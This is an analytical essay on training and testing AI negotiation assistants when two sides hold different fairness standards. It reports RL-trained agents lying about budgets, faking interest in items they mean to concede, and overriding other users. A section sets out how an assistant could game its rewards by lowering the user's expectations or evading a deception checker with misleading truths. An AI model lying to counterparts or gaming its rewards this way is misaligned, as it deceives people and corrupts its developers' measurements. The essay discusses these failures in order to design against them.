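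Samin suggests refusing all the early unfair offers outright, bargaining until the counterpart makes their best one, and drawing lots only on that. This removes the extra draws, but the assistant has to know which offer is final and then stick to the result. A counterpart whose other client has just dropped out may have an honest reason to come back with a better offer. If the assistant considers such offers, opportunists will invent lost clients, but refusing them loses the user good deals. Nobody in the discussion of Samin's post had a rule that handles both cases.

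The assistant also needs to know what the counterpart would get without a deal. Suppose they have another client who would pay 200 dollars. If the assistant accepts a demand for 500 dollars 60% of the time, making that demand brings the counterpart 380 dollars on average, because they fall back on the 200 when the assistant refuses. That is more than the 300 dollars they would get by accepting pay by hours. To bring their average below 300 dollars, the assistant has to cut its chance of accepting to just under one third.

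Counterparts can exploit this by lying about what a deal is worth to them. Yudkowsky describes the only seller of a used car in town, who values it at 5,000 dollars, and the only buyer, who values it at 8,000. They would gain equally at a price of 6,500. But if the buyer convinces the seller's assistant that the car is worth only 6,000 to them, the equal split seems to be 5,500. The assistant then accepts 5,500 with certainty, and the buyer keeps 2,500 of the 3,000-dollar surplus. The lottery, which discourages people from exaggerating what they deserve, can't stop them from understating what they gain.

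Samin advises refusing any threat from someone whose payoffs are completely unknown. This seems too strict for an ordinary sale, because an assistant can usually make some estimate of the payoffs from prices and past deals. If the range of estimates is wide, the assistant has reason to accept with a lower probability, though this will lose more deals.

Some offers don't depend on the assistant's policy at all. Yudkowsky says that nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A price that a shop set years ago for everyone is fairly similar to the field's yield. But a company can also send an employee with no authority to bargain in order to make its low offer look just as fixed. Samin would treat that offer like any other demand, since otherwise companies would have a reason to send such employees. A critic replied that if the assistant can commit to ignoring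 the other side's commitments, the other side can do the same, and then the two clash.

### Drawing lots with people

Human responders as a group already behave a little as Yudkowsky's formula prescribes. In one set of ultimatum game results that he cites, people accepted $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. On average, a proposer can expect to keep $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4, and only $3.15 by offering $3. Small departures from an equal split cost the proposer almost nothing, but larger ones cost much more than they would under the formula.

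Yudkowsky thinks this harshness may make sense if some responders accept nearly anything, because those responders tempt proposers to make everyone low offers. Assistants that accept any split would have the same effect. Suppose one in ten does, and a counterpart can't tell which. A counterpart that asks for 500 dollars then gets 320 on average, even if the other nine use the 60% lottery. Those nine would have to lower their chance of accepting to just under 56% to make the demand unprofitable again.

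But the percentages describe groups, and most people in them probably just decided yes or no. A counterpart may react differently to a program that says it has a 40% chance of rejecting their offer. The post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told their boss that the chance they would stay was 100% after a top performance rating, 90% after an average one and 50% if they were put on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss took it well, but the employee ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company. A commenter warned that in most other workplaces, people would stop trusting a colleague who did this.

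The boss didn't see the roll either. An assistant that says "the draw went against you" could be refusing without having drawn at all, or could have drawn again until it liked the answer. The employee offered to publish a hash of the random seed, a kind of fingerprint that fixes a number in advance without revealing it. It would be safer for both sides to choose secret numbers, exchange hashes, then reveal the numbers and use their sum for the draw, so that neither controls the result. Two AI agents could do this in a second, but a person bargaining over a 1,000-dollar job may not want to learn how hashes work.

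Someone who sincerely believes in equal shares may also see the lottery as a threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* asks how refusing a low offer differs from threatening the proposer, and the replies disagree. One says demanding an equal split isn't a threat but demanding 9 dollars out of 10 is, because the wider culture considers only the first legitimate. That distinction works for windfalls, where most people accept equal shares, but it doesn't settle a dispute in which the two sides disagree about what is legitimate.

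### A user who would rather take the 500

The user may reasonably ask why they should accept an average of 300 dollars when 500 is on the table. The lottery only pays if it changes what counterparts ask for. Suppose a sincere equal-splitter asks for 500, would settle for 400 and would refuse 300. An opportunist knows the assistant's policy, asks for whatever pays best and would accept 300. The user then gets, on average:

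| Assistant's policy | Against the sincere equal-splitter | Against the opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any demand up to an equal split | 500 | 500 |
| Meet midway between the two claims | 600 | 350 |
| Insist on 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Use the lottery | 300 | 700 |

Meeting midway does best with honest people and worst with opportunists, who claim the whole 1,000. The lottery does at least as well with either group as insisting on 700. It beats accepting an equal split only if more than half of the counterparts are informed opportunists, and it beats meeting midway only if more than about 46% are.

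The assistant can safely relax the rule and accept an equal split only when the evidence of a counterpart's sincerity is hard to fake. If it accepted an equal split from anyone who seemed honest, counterparts would gain by seeming honest whether or not they were.

In a single deal with a stranger who knows nothing about the assistant's policy, the lottery barely helps the user. The counterpart has already asked for 500, and a refusal can't change that. The lottery costs the user 200 dollars on average, and any benefit goes to other users of the same assistant, whose counterparts may hear that exaggerated claims don't work. A developer could well decide that this benefit is worth having, but shouldn't make one user pay for it without asking them. If the user would rather have the 500, the assistant can propose 700, then 600, and accept the equal split if the counterpart rejects both.

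With a counterpart the user will meet again, a firm policy is worth more because a refusal can affect later offers. Both sides also lose more, since each draw that results in a refusal loses them money and perhaps goodwill. If a counterpart expects the assistant to adopt their standard after several refusals to stop the losses, they will keep asking until it does. Samin thinks an agent dealing with unfamiliar agents probably shouldn't change its standard just because they reject it often, and certainly shouldn't move towards a lopsided one.

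Parties who deal with each other repeatedly also have better options than a lottery. The two workers can agree on a rule for the next ten jobs before they know who will work the longer hours on each. A worker who expects to work more on about half of them has little to gain from arguing for either rule.

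## Training a negotiator to work with several standards

An assistant can switch between pay by hours and an equal split only if it learned to propose both in training. Self-play with reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, tends to leave them able to propose only one. The agent practices against copies of itself, and reinforcement learning makes actions that earned a high reward more likely next time.

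Suppose two such agents practice on the 1,000-dollar job. Each proposes either 500/500 or 700/300, and both get nothing if the proposals differ. At first, each proposes the equal split 60% of the time. The agent playing the user then earns an average of 300 dollars by proposing the equal split and 280 by proposing 700/300. The agent playing the counterpart earns 300 dollars by proposing the equal split and 120 by proposing 700/300. Training therefore pushes both towards the equal split until they always propose it. If both had started by proposing the equal split 30% of the time, the same training would have pushed them to 700/300. Either pair always agrees in self-play, but an agent from one pair and an agent from the other would never agree, so both would earn nothing.

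*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) notes that self-play works very well in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. But when a game has several good outcomes, neither copy of the agent gains by trying a different one alone, so self-play stops producing new behavior. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the result as arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together.

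### When there is more than one way to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues argued in 2021 that the usual tests of cooperation miss this problem. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, so separately trained agents have little to disagree about. A bargaining problem, in their terms, has several efficient equilibria that the two sides rank differently. They illustrate the difference with two people who want to go to a concert together, and who must each choose Bach or Stravinsky:

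| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

In pure coordination, the players only have to pick the same concert. In the symmetric game they want different concerts, but they can toss a coin to choose, which gives each an average payoff of 2.5. The coin toss is optimal under every impartial welfare function, meaning one that ignores which player is which.

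The asymmetric game is harder because the three functions favor different outcomes. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs and ranks Bach highest, with a total of 5. The egalitarian function ranks Stravinsky highest because the worse-off player gets 2 there. Nash's product is highest for a coin toss, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Agents trained on different functions may therefore never end up at the same concert.

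Impartiality still excludes some outcomes. Given a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial function selects the second pair, because swapping the players would turn it into (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10).

Stastny and colleagues trained agents on repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the asymmetric concert game, and on two games played on a grid with coins. In the original Coin Game, a player earns one point for taking any coin but loses two when the other player takes a coin of the first player's color. In the bargaining version, the players earn the most in total by stepping onto a shared coin together, but one of them benefits more. An agent that cares about equality therefore sometimes lets the worse-off player take a private coin.

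One of the two learning methods, LOLA, takes account of how the other player will learn and has no explicit welfare function. The other is a form of tit-for-tat. It first trains a cooperative policy that maximizes a chosen welfare function and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward. During play, it compares the other player's moves with the cooperative policy and temporarily switches to the punishment policy if it detects cheating.

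Separately trained agents usually still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the bargaining games, cooperation broke down between agents with different welfare functions. In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents didn't count the other player's choice as cheating but had no way to respond to it, so the two players kept going to different concerts. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a move aimed at equality for cheating and punished it.

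The scoring was lenient in that it rated each result by whichever welfare function in use gave it the highest score, so agents lost nothing for settling on the "wrong" standard. But some of the evidence is weak. Stastny and colleagues discarded training runs that had learned the wrong outcome, and nearly all the LOLA agents in the coin bargaining game were egalitarian, which left little disagreement to measure.

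### Norm-adaptive policies and their price

Their remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can act on several standards depending on what the counterpart has done so far. They gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one:

1. The agent picks a function from its set, at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set.
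3. If the other player is cheating, the agent punishes as before.

The order of the last two steps matters, because the agent checks for an honest disagreement before it punishes anyone.

If two agents both accept two standards, the equal split and payment by hours, and each draws one at random, they will match half the time and need two draws on average. If they have different favorites and each gives its own 90% of the weight, they will match only 18% of the time and need between five and six draws on average. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

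The drawback is that a stubborn counterpart gets its way, and Stastny and colleagues show that some such tradeoff is unavoidable. Suppose the user's agent insists on pay by hours, the counterpart's insists on the equal split, and each standard is an equilibrium when both agents follow it. The user can then get at most 500 dollars. If insisting on pay by hours got the user more than that from an equal-splitter, accepting the equal split would not be the best response to it, and the equal split would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the counterpart can get at most 300 dollars. Even the best outcome between two firm agents therefore wastes 200 dollars. An agent can do better only by being willing to switch standards, but then the other side gains by refusing to switch.

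In these experiments, each agent knew the other's payoffs, and people wrote both the list of standards and the rule for switching between them. An assistant has to estimate the other side's payoffs, and may face a counterpart whose standard isn't on its list.

### From small games to language models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) moved the problem to a board game played by language models. On one of its boards, two players border the same neutral province. Giving the province to either player is an efficient equilibrium, but each player prefers a different one. Two capable players should be able to agree on one of them by talking.

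*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tested agents that infer the other side's strategy and respond to it. In a 200-round concert game whose payoffs the agents had to learn, the best method followed an equilibrium 78.6% of the time near the end. This suggests that such agents can often avoid breakdown, but a stubborn counterpart can still push them into the equilibrium it prefers.

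*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning turned language models that were inclined to cooperate into opportunists that could exploit even advanced models. Advantage Alignment, a training method that accounts for how the other agent learns, produced agents that earned more together and still resisted greedy partners. The tests were social dilemmas, though, so they don't show what an agent should do when two sincerely held fairness standards conflict.

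### What rewarding points did to even-handedness

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) used 5,808 human dialogues to train models to divide books, hats and balls. Models that only imitated people compromised too readily. Reinforcement learning made them better negotiators, but they sometimes pretended to want a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, traced a further problem to the practice partner. About 80% of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a partner that imitates them agrees to almost anything. In one practice dialogue, it accepted a deal worth 8 points to the trained agent and nothing to itself. An agent with such a partner never learns that people walk away. Chawla and colleagues therefore varied both the reward and the partner, and had each agent negotiate with about 100 people. Four of the six agents scored as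 follows, out of a possible 10 points each:

| Reward in training | Practice partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitates people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% |
| Fairness formula | Imitates people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% |

The agents' own points didn't differ reliably, but the people's did. An agent that cared only about its own points became fairly even-handed after practicing with a selfish partner, presumably because it had to find trades the partner would accept.

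The fairness formula in the last row is the Fehr–Schmidt formula with both weights set to 0.75. It reduced breakdowns but also commits the agent to equal shares. On the 1,000-dollar job, a 700/300 split in the user's favor scores 400 for the user (700 − 0.75 × 400), while an equal split scores 500. An assistant trained this way would give up the user's claim to pay based on hours worked before the counterpart said anything.

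### Fairness constraints at the moment of decision

A developer can also leave the trained model alone and correct its proposals as it makes them. In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh (2026) argues that training rewards can't reliably produce fair outcomes, and cites the damage that reward-maximizing did in *Deal or No Deal?*. The system uses a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a proposed payoff for each side. At every step, a formula nudges the proposal towards three conditions: each side beats its outside option, each gets close to a reference share, and the gap between their payoffs stays within 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

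At least 99.7% of the proposals beat both sides' outside options, the average gap stayed within the limit, and the total payoff was at most 3% lower than under Nash's rule. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes a similar system that aims to maximize Nash's product of gains and applies the nudges only in the last steps. The system reached 99% of the best possible score on artificial problems, 89% on *Deal or No Deal?* problems and 54% on a set of human negotiations about camping supplies.

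The advantage for an assistant is that a developer could swap one standard for another without retraining, but someone still has to choose the rule. On the 1,000-dollar job, a gap limit of 0.15 allows no split more unequal than 575/425, so it would rule out the user's standard. Both systems also recommend a split as a neutral third party would, and don't have to deal with a counterpart who refuses it or who lied about the inputs.

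### Narrow practice in recent experiments

Reinforcement learning can now train a language model to bargain very hard. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against one seller and rewarded it for the share of the surplus it captured. Its share in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. Early in training, it opened so low that the seller walked away. It then learned to concede a little, and finally to talk the seller down. Against a stronger seller it had not trained against, its reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, which was still the highest of the buyers tested.

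Some of that skill should worry users. In a sample negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 but told the seller it could not pay more than $30. Nothing in the reward discouraged the lie. The buyer also took 70% of the surplus from sellers prompted to plead desperately for a better price.

A careless reward can produce the opposite fault, a negotiator that accepts deals at a loss. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate skilled bargainers, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus. But the larger model, when selling, closed only 49% of feasible deals with its main opponent, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning raised that to 99% but removed most of the extra surplus. The reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting a loss, so agents learned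 to close deals. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller seller's rate of selling anyway rose from 0.25% to 6.5% against a model it hadn't trained with. Bergemann and colleagues recommend penalizing deals made at a loss and training against more than one opponent.

Adding a second training partner from the same developer may not be enough. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained small sellers against two GPT buyers, then tested them on a newer GPT buyer and a Claude buyer. One seller's average score improved, but most of the gain came from the GPT buyer. They tested only one buyer from each model family, so they can't say whether family caused the difference, but a developer who tested only on the GPT buyer would have overestimated the seller.

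Training against counterparts that differ only in name doesn't help much either. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trained a model against copies of itself with opposed personalities. The hardest pair, in which one copy wanted perfect order and the other wanted chaos, still agreed 82.5% of the time. People who believe they earned the money may be less willing to agree.

### Where the practice partners come from

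Scripted partners are the easiest to control. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) creates a varied population by randomly changing what each partner is rewarded for. A developer could similarly vary how much partners care about equality, hours or market price. Since the program assigns each partner's standard, the developer can check whether the assistant inferred it correctly. But people behave less consistently than scripted partners.

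Transcripts of human negotiations capture the untidiness of real bargaining, but they lack labels because they seldom show whether a speaker believed their own argument. Models can also learn bad habits from them. Singh and colleagues note that negotiators anchor on first offers and often take an early deal instead of looking for a better one, and that models trained on their records do the same.

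A third source is a language model told to act like a member of another society. González Bonorino and colleagues built such agents from web pages about each society, including pages from Wikipedia and National Geographic. They asked GPT-3.5 about every split in steps of 10%, 100 times each. The agents for the Machiguenga and the Tsimane were more selfish than those for the Aché, which matches the anthropological findings. But the agents refused offers more often than the real people.

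The model may have been recalling published studies. The field results for these societies had been public since 2001, and the web searches could also have returned them. The excess refusals suggest that the model wasn't copying the figures, since real Tsimane responders refused none of 70 offers, but it could still have learned which societies generally share more. The agent for the Yanomami, who had never played these games, offered little and refused low offers, but there were no field results to check this against. González Bonorino and colleagues say a better test would be to build the agents for an unstudied society before running the experiment there.

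Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, consider prompting inadequate because safety training makes models poor at representing some groups' values. They fine-tuned models for eight countries on about 150,000 questions and answers based on the World Values Survey, matching the proportion of people in each country who gave each answer. This preserves some of the disagreement within a country, which a single profile doesn't. But the models were trained on survey answers about values rather than bargaining decisions, and the finished agents argued over opinions, not money.

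Running one Hadza profile a hundred times also doesn't show how a hundred different Hadza people would negotiate, and an assistant that practiced with characters based on nationality would mainly learn stereotypes. It seems better to have a script select each counterpart's fairness standard at random, and to use language models only to put that standard into words.

### A proposed training scheme

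The scheme below is a proposal, and its numbers are only illustrative.

Each practice negotiation starts with a generated job, including the true hours, any outside offers and a mandate from a simulated user. For the 1,000-dollar job, the mandate might be to argue for pay by hours, aim for 700 dollars and accept nothing below 400.

The program then picks a counterpart at random. Half the counterparts sincerely hold one of the common standards, some more strongly than others. Another 20% share the user's standard but have different records of the hours. The other 30% are insincere and cite whichever standard favors them most. Models from several developers write the counterparts' messages, so that the assistant can't recognize a type by its phrasing.

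Some of the insincere counterparts should be learning agents that train against the assistant. A scripted counterpart asks for the same amount whatever the assistant does, so refusing it some of the time, as Yudkowsky's rule requires, would appear only to lose deals. The assistant can learn that refusals discourage exaggeration only if its counterparts can respond to them by asking for less.

A deal that gives the user x dollars earns the reward

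R = min(1, (x − 400)/300) − D

where D is a penalty for deception. A deal at 700 earns 1 and a deal at 600 earns two thirds. No deal earns 0 before any penalty, and the program replaces the first term with −1 for any deal below 400, so that closing at a loss is worse than leaving. Because of the cap at 1, the assistant gains nothing by taking 800 from someone whose rent is due.

At fixed points, the assistant privately records how likely it thinks the counterpart is to hold each standard and to be sincere. The program scores these estimates separately by comparing them with the truth. It uses that score to train only the estimates, so the assistant isn't rewarded for spending the user's money to improve them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It trained a small model directly to infer its counterpart's preferences and predict the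 next move, and the model also became a stronger negotiator.

### How an assistant could game the rewards

The outcome reward depends on the mandate, so an assistant that helps to set the mandate can raise its reward by lowering the user's expectations. A deal at 500 scores 0.33 if the user's limit is 400, but 0.5 if the assistant has talked the user down to 300. The program should score the deal against what the simulated user wanted before talking to the assistant. The reward also counts only what the program measures. An assistant could reach 700 in cash by promising that the user will work free next month, or by exploiting a flaw in the simulated counterpart. Liu and colleagues had to block seller offers below cost for this reason.

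Even without cheating, the mix of counterparts determines how tough the assistant becomes. Suppose it can't tell which of the people asking for 500 are sincere. The sincere ones refuse anything less, while the others will accept 300. Agreeing to 500 scores 0.33 every time, while insisting on keeping 700 scores 1 with the insincere ones and 0 with the sincere ones. The assistant will learn to insist on 700 if more than a third of them are insincere. The threshold was 71% when the reward was counted in plain dollars. Nobody knows the true share of insincere people among real counterparts, so a developer should train with several different shares.

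The assistant could raise its inference score by learning the program's patterns instead of learning about people. If only insincere counterparts call themselves partners, for example, it will learn to distrust the word. It could also record the right answer and then ignore it when making offers, much as the informed sellers did in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations. This wouldn't lower its inference score, although it might lower its outcome reward.

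The deception penalty depends on a checker that compares the assistant's claims with the generated facts. On average, the penalty has to outweigh what the assistant gains by lying. If inventing another client raises the deal from 500 to 600, the lie is worth 0.33. A checker that catches half of such lies needs a penalty above 0.67, and one that catches a tenth needs a penalty above 3.3. The assistant may then switch to statements that are true but misleading, such as "other clients have asked about my time" when none of them made an offer. A stricter checker would catch more of these, but it would also flag some honest claims. If the penalty is large, the assistant could then learn to stop mentioning the user's real strengths, including the 70 hours.

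## Testing inference and accommodation

An assistant can earn a high reward in training just by learning the habits of the program that trained it, so a developer also has to test it on jobs and counterparts that were not in its training. Several research groups have built large tests of negotiating agents that measure bargaining skill fairly well, but none of those described here deliberately gives the two sides different fairness standards.

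### What the big tournaments count

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts cases from negotiation courses at an American business school. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds about, for example, a job offer or the price of a property. Each side has a private formula that turns the contract terms into a payoff, and a private payoff for walking away. An agent's score is its share of the total that the two sides gain by making a deal instead of walking away.

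Thirteen models took part after passing a screening that required them to walk away from a negotiation where no deal was possible. They negotiated with copies of themselves and with each other. Matches between different models are a form of cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners it wasn't trained with.

The study also includes 167 sessions with business students. In 23 of them, two students negotiated a job offer with each other and achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible joint gain. In the same case, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96% and pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80%. In the other sessions, students faced GPT-5, which took 60% of the gain when only a price was at stake. In a hiring case with several issues, the students took 54%. That lead could easily be due to chance, even though they had just been coached for that kind of case.

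When scores are based on shares, an assistant that accommodates its counterpart can score the same as one that is exploited. An assistant that accepts 500 of the 1,000 dollars scores 50% whether its counterpart sincerely believes in equal splits and would refuse anything less, or is bluffing. Zhu and colleagues varied the payoffs and the models, but not the fairness standards.

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 5, 2026) reported on a tournament among five leading models without naming them. This is almost certainly the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues published in April alongside their training experiments, since the university and the numbers of negotiations and models match. If so, the models were o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, all from 2025, so "leading" is out of date.

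Those models haggled over 600 products, a third of which had no price that suited both sides. The most successful, o3, opened at about three times its cost when selling, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, closed 96% of the feasible deals and kept 77% of the surplus in them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest when buying, and it got the smallest share (24%) and closed the fewest deals (86%).

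In the MIT competition that MIT Sloan described, by contrast, dominant agents lost more deals. One possible reason for the difference is that the Yale agents had no reason to reject a profitable price as unfair. They were instructed to value no deal at zero and any profit above that. A buyer also couldn't see the seller's cost, so it couldn't tell that the seller was taking 77%. Bergemann and colleagues varied the reservation values but not the fairness standards. A counterpart who knows the numbers and believes in equal shares might walk away from an opening offer of three times the seller's cost.

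### Scores that depend on who else is playing

An agent's average score in a tournament also depends on which other agents enter. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan address this with a meta-game in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had models divide items that each side valued differently, then treated the choice of model as a game in itself. An equilibrium of that game is a mix of models in which no user would gain by switching to another model.

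An agent's average result depends on the mix of counterparts it is tested against. In an invented example, two flexible agents get 500 dollars each, a firm agent gets 600 from a flexible one and leaves it 400, and two firm agents get nothing. If all the counterparts are flexible, a firm agent averages 600 and a flexible agent 500. If half are firm, the firm agent averages 300 and the flexible agent 450. Both average 480 when one counterpart in five is firm.

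Smithline and colleagues compare models rather than fairness standards. But a developer could use the same method to compare a policy that insists on equal splits, one that insists on pay by hours, and one that adapts to the counterpart's norm. The developer could then see which one users would still choose once the others were common.

The entrants should also differ in ability. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* varied capability, the number of agents and how competitive the game was, across more than 5,000 games and 30 models. It found that more capable agents created more joint value and also took more of it from weaker ones.

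Some failures to agree have nothing to do with fairness. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments where simulated users had everyday tasks and a shared resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. Three of the environments are available as a benchmark called MAMUBench. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people.

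Blocking agents from ordering food until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the orders again. Someone who saw only that the agents hadn't agreed might have blamed conflicting principles. The experiment compares one agent with several, so it can't show how much harm different fairness standards would add.

### A proposed test

The test below is a proposal, and its design tries to isolate the effect of the standards. Each session is a job that pays 1,000 dollars if the two sides agree. Neither has another client, so the surplus is always 1,000. One side worked 70 hours and the other 30. The developer then varies four things:

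- whether the user believes in equal shares or pay by hours
- which of those two the counterpart claims to believe in
- whether the counterpart is sincere or an opportunist
- whether the counterpart is a person or an AI agent

That gives 16 combinations. In half of them, the two sides name the same standard. These sessions are the baseline, because if the assistant fails to agree there, a clash of standards can't be the cause.

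An opportunist claims a fairness standard only if it gives them a larger share, so the test has to set each counterpart's hours to make the claimed standard favor them. Counterparts who claim equal shares worked 30 hours, and those who claim pay by hours worked 70. Sincere and opportunistic counterparts in the same position open with the same message and the same demand. They differ in the least they would accept and in how they divided an earlier job, and the assistant may ask how they divided it. A few extra sessions should use a standard that wasn't in the assistant's training, such as the market price.

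Agents should make binding offers through a separate command, as in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, so that nobody has to guess whether a figure in a message was an offer.

A developer can program an AI counterpart to be sincere, but has to find human counterparts who already are. One way is to have volunteers divide earnings many times in changing positions, then invite those who keep to one rule even when it costs them money. Based on Ubeda's results at Oxford, the developer would have to screen about 860 people to find 100 who consistently split equally. People who consistently divide by hours worked seem to be even rarer, so the developer would need a looser criterion for them. Opportunists are easier to recruit because the developer can pay people whatever they win and tell them they may cite any principle.

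People should also earn the money through real work, since nobody can claim a larger share of a windfall based on hours worked. They could divide 20 dollars instead of 1,000, but then the AI counterparts should divide 20 as well, because some models' offers change with the sum.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Deals, as a share of the sessions in which some split would suit both sides |
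| Surplus realized | What the two sides take home together, divided by 1,000 dollars |
| Payoff against the mandate | The user's average payoff, and how often a deal breaks the user's limits |
| Inference | How often the assistant's likeliest hypothesis is right, and how well its stated probabilities match the facts |
| Liar's gain | The most a counterpart can earn by misstating its standard, minus what it earns by stating it truthfully |
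| Honesty | The share of sessions in which the assistant says something false or misleading |
| Counterpart's view | The counterpart's rating of the deal, before and after seeing the facts |

The first two are equal in a simple division of cash. They differ only when agents discard money, as in Yudkowsky's scheme, or pay for delay.

The mandate matters because a deal can look good by every other measure and still violate it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally cost 1,000. The agent bought it for 900, saving 100 dollars on the usual price but overspending its user's budget by 400. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* separately scores the value an agent captures for its user and how carefully the agent acts, which helps to catch an agent that got a good deal by luck.

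To test inference, the developer can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the assistant's stated probability that the counterpart is sincere and the truth (1 if sincere, 0 if not), averaged over sessions. Suppose half the counterparts are sincere. An assistant that always gives sincerity a 50% chance scores 0.25. One that always gives it 90% scores (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, which is worse. The opening demand doesn't distinguish sincere counterparts from insincere ones, so 50% is the best answer at that point, and a confident guess is a fault even when it is right. A good inference score isn't enough, because the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment knew what the other side wanted but didn't bargain any better as a result.

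Honesty should be measured separately because lying can help an agent get a larger share. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to judge the transcripts, and the estimated lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, by about 2 percentage points for a typical difference in lie rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in cases with several issues and 50% when only a price was at stake. The proposed job also involves a single sum, so it would probably lead to more lies than a negotiation over several issues. But the program has the true hours and can check claims about them without a judge.

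The counterpart's view of the deal is worth collecting only when the counterpart is a person, and even then a single rating could mislead. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they were losing money. Asking for a second rating after the counterpart has seen the hours and the user's limits would show whether they were content with the deal or just uninformed.

### An invented result

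Suppose the user worked 70 hours and believes pay should be divided by hours worked. Every counterpart worked 30 hours and asks for an equal split. Half of the counterparts sincerely believe an equal split is fair and refuse anything below 400 dollars. The others privately accept division by hours and would take 300 dollars.

The yielder agrees to 500/500 and assumes anyone who asks for half is 90% likely to be sincere. The insister never accepts less than 700 for the user and assumes the chance of sincerity is 10%. The checker asks how the counterpart divided an earlier job. Ninety percent of sincere counterparts can point to an equal split that cost them money, and so can 20% of the others. The checker gives those people 400 and offers everyone else 300. All the figures are invented, although the first five rows follow from these assumptions.

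| Invented results | Yielder | Insister | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate (and surplus realized) | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| User's average payoff | $500 | $350 | $610 |
| Right about sincerity | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Liar's gain | $200 | $0 | $20 |
| Sessions with a false or misleading claim | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Counterpart's rating, out of 7 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

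The yielder would rank first on a leaderboard based on agreements, honesty or counterpart satisfaction. It is also the easiest to exploit, since anyone who worked 30 hours can gain another 200 dollars by claiming to believe in equal shares. The insister doesn't concede anything to liars, but it loses every deal with a counterpart who sincerely believes in equal shares.

The checker's lead is insecure because opportunists could learn to produce a record of an equal split. If they all did, the liar's gain would rise from 20 to 100 dollars, the user's average would fall to 570, and the Brier score would worsen to 0.39, nearly as bad as the yielder's. A fixed script of lies therefore gives only a lower bound on the liar's gain. To get a closer estimate, the developer should train a counterpart to find the most profitable lie against the finished assistant.

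Small differences between agents also take many sessions to establish. Telling a 95% agreement rate from a 90% one takes about 435 sessions per agent. Zhu and colleagues ran six per case for each pairing of models and roles, which is enough for one pooled ranking but wouldn't be enough for any single combination here. AI counterparts can supply hundreds of sessions cheaply. In tests with people, the developer will probably be able to detect only large differences.

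### When a score misleads

An assistant may offer 40% because it has read that people offer 40%. To check for this, the developer can change the job so that the textbook answer no longer makes sense. Suppose the job pays 1,600 dollars and the counterpart has another client who would pay 600. The surplus is still 1,000. An assistant that applies the usual percentage to the full payment offers 640, only 40 dollars more than the counterpart could get from the other client. One that applies it to the surplus offers 600 plus 400, or 1,000. The developer should also keep some test cases private, because Zhu and colleagues have published their code and transcripts, and later models may have trained on them.

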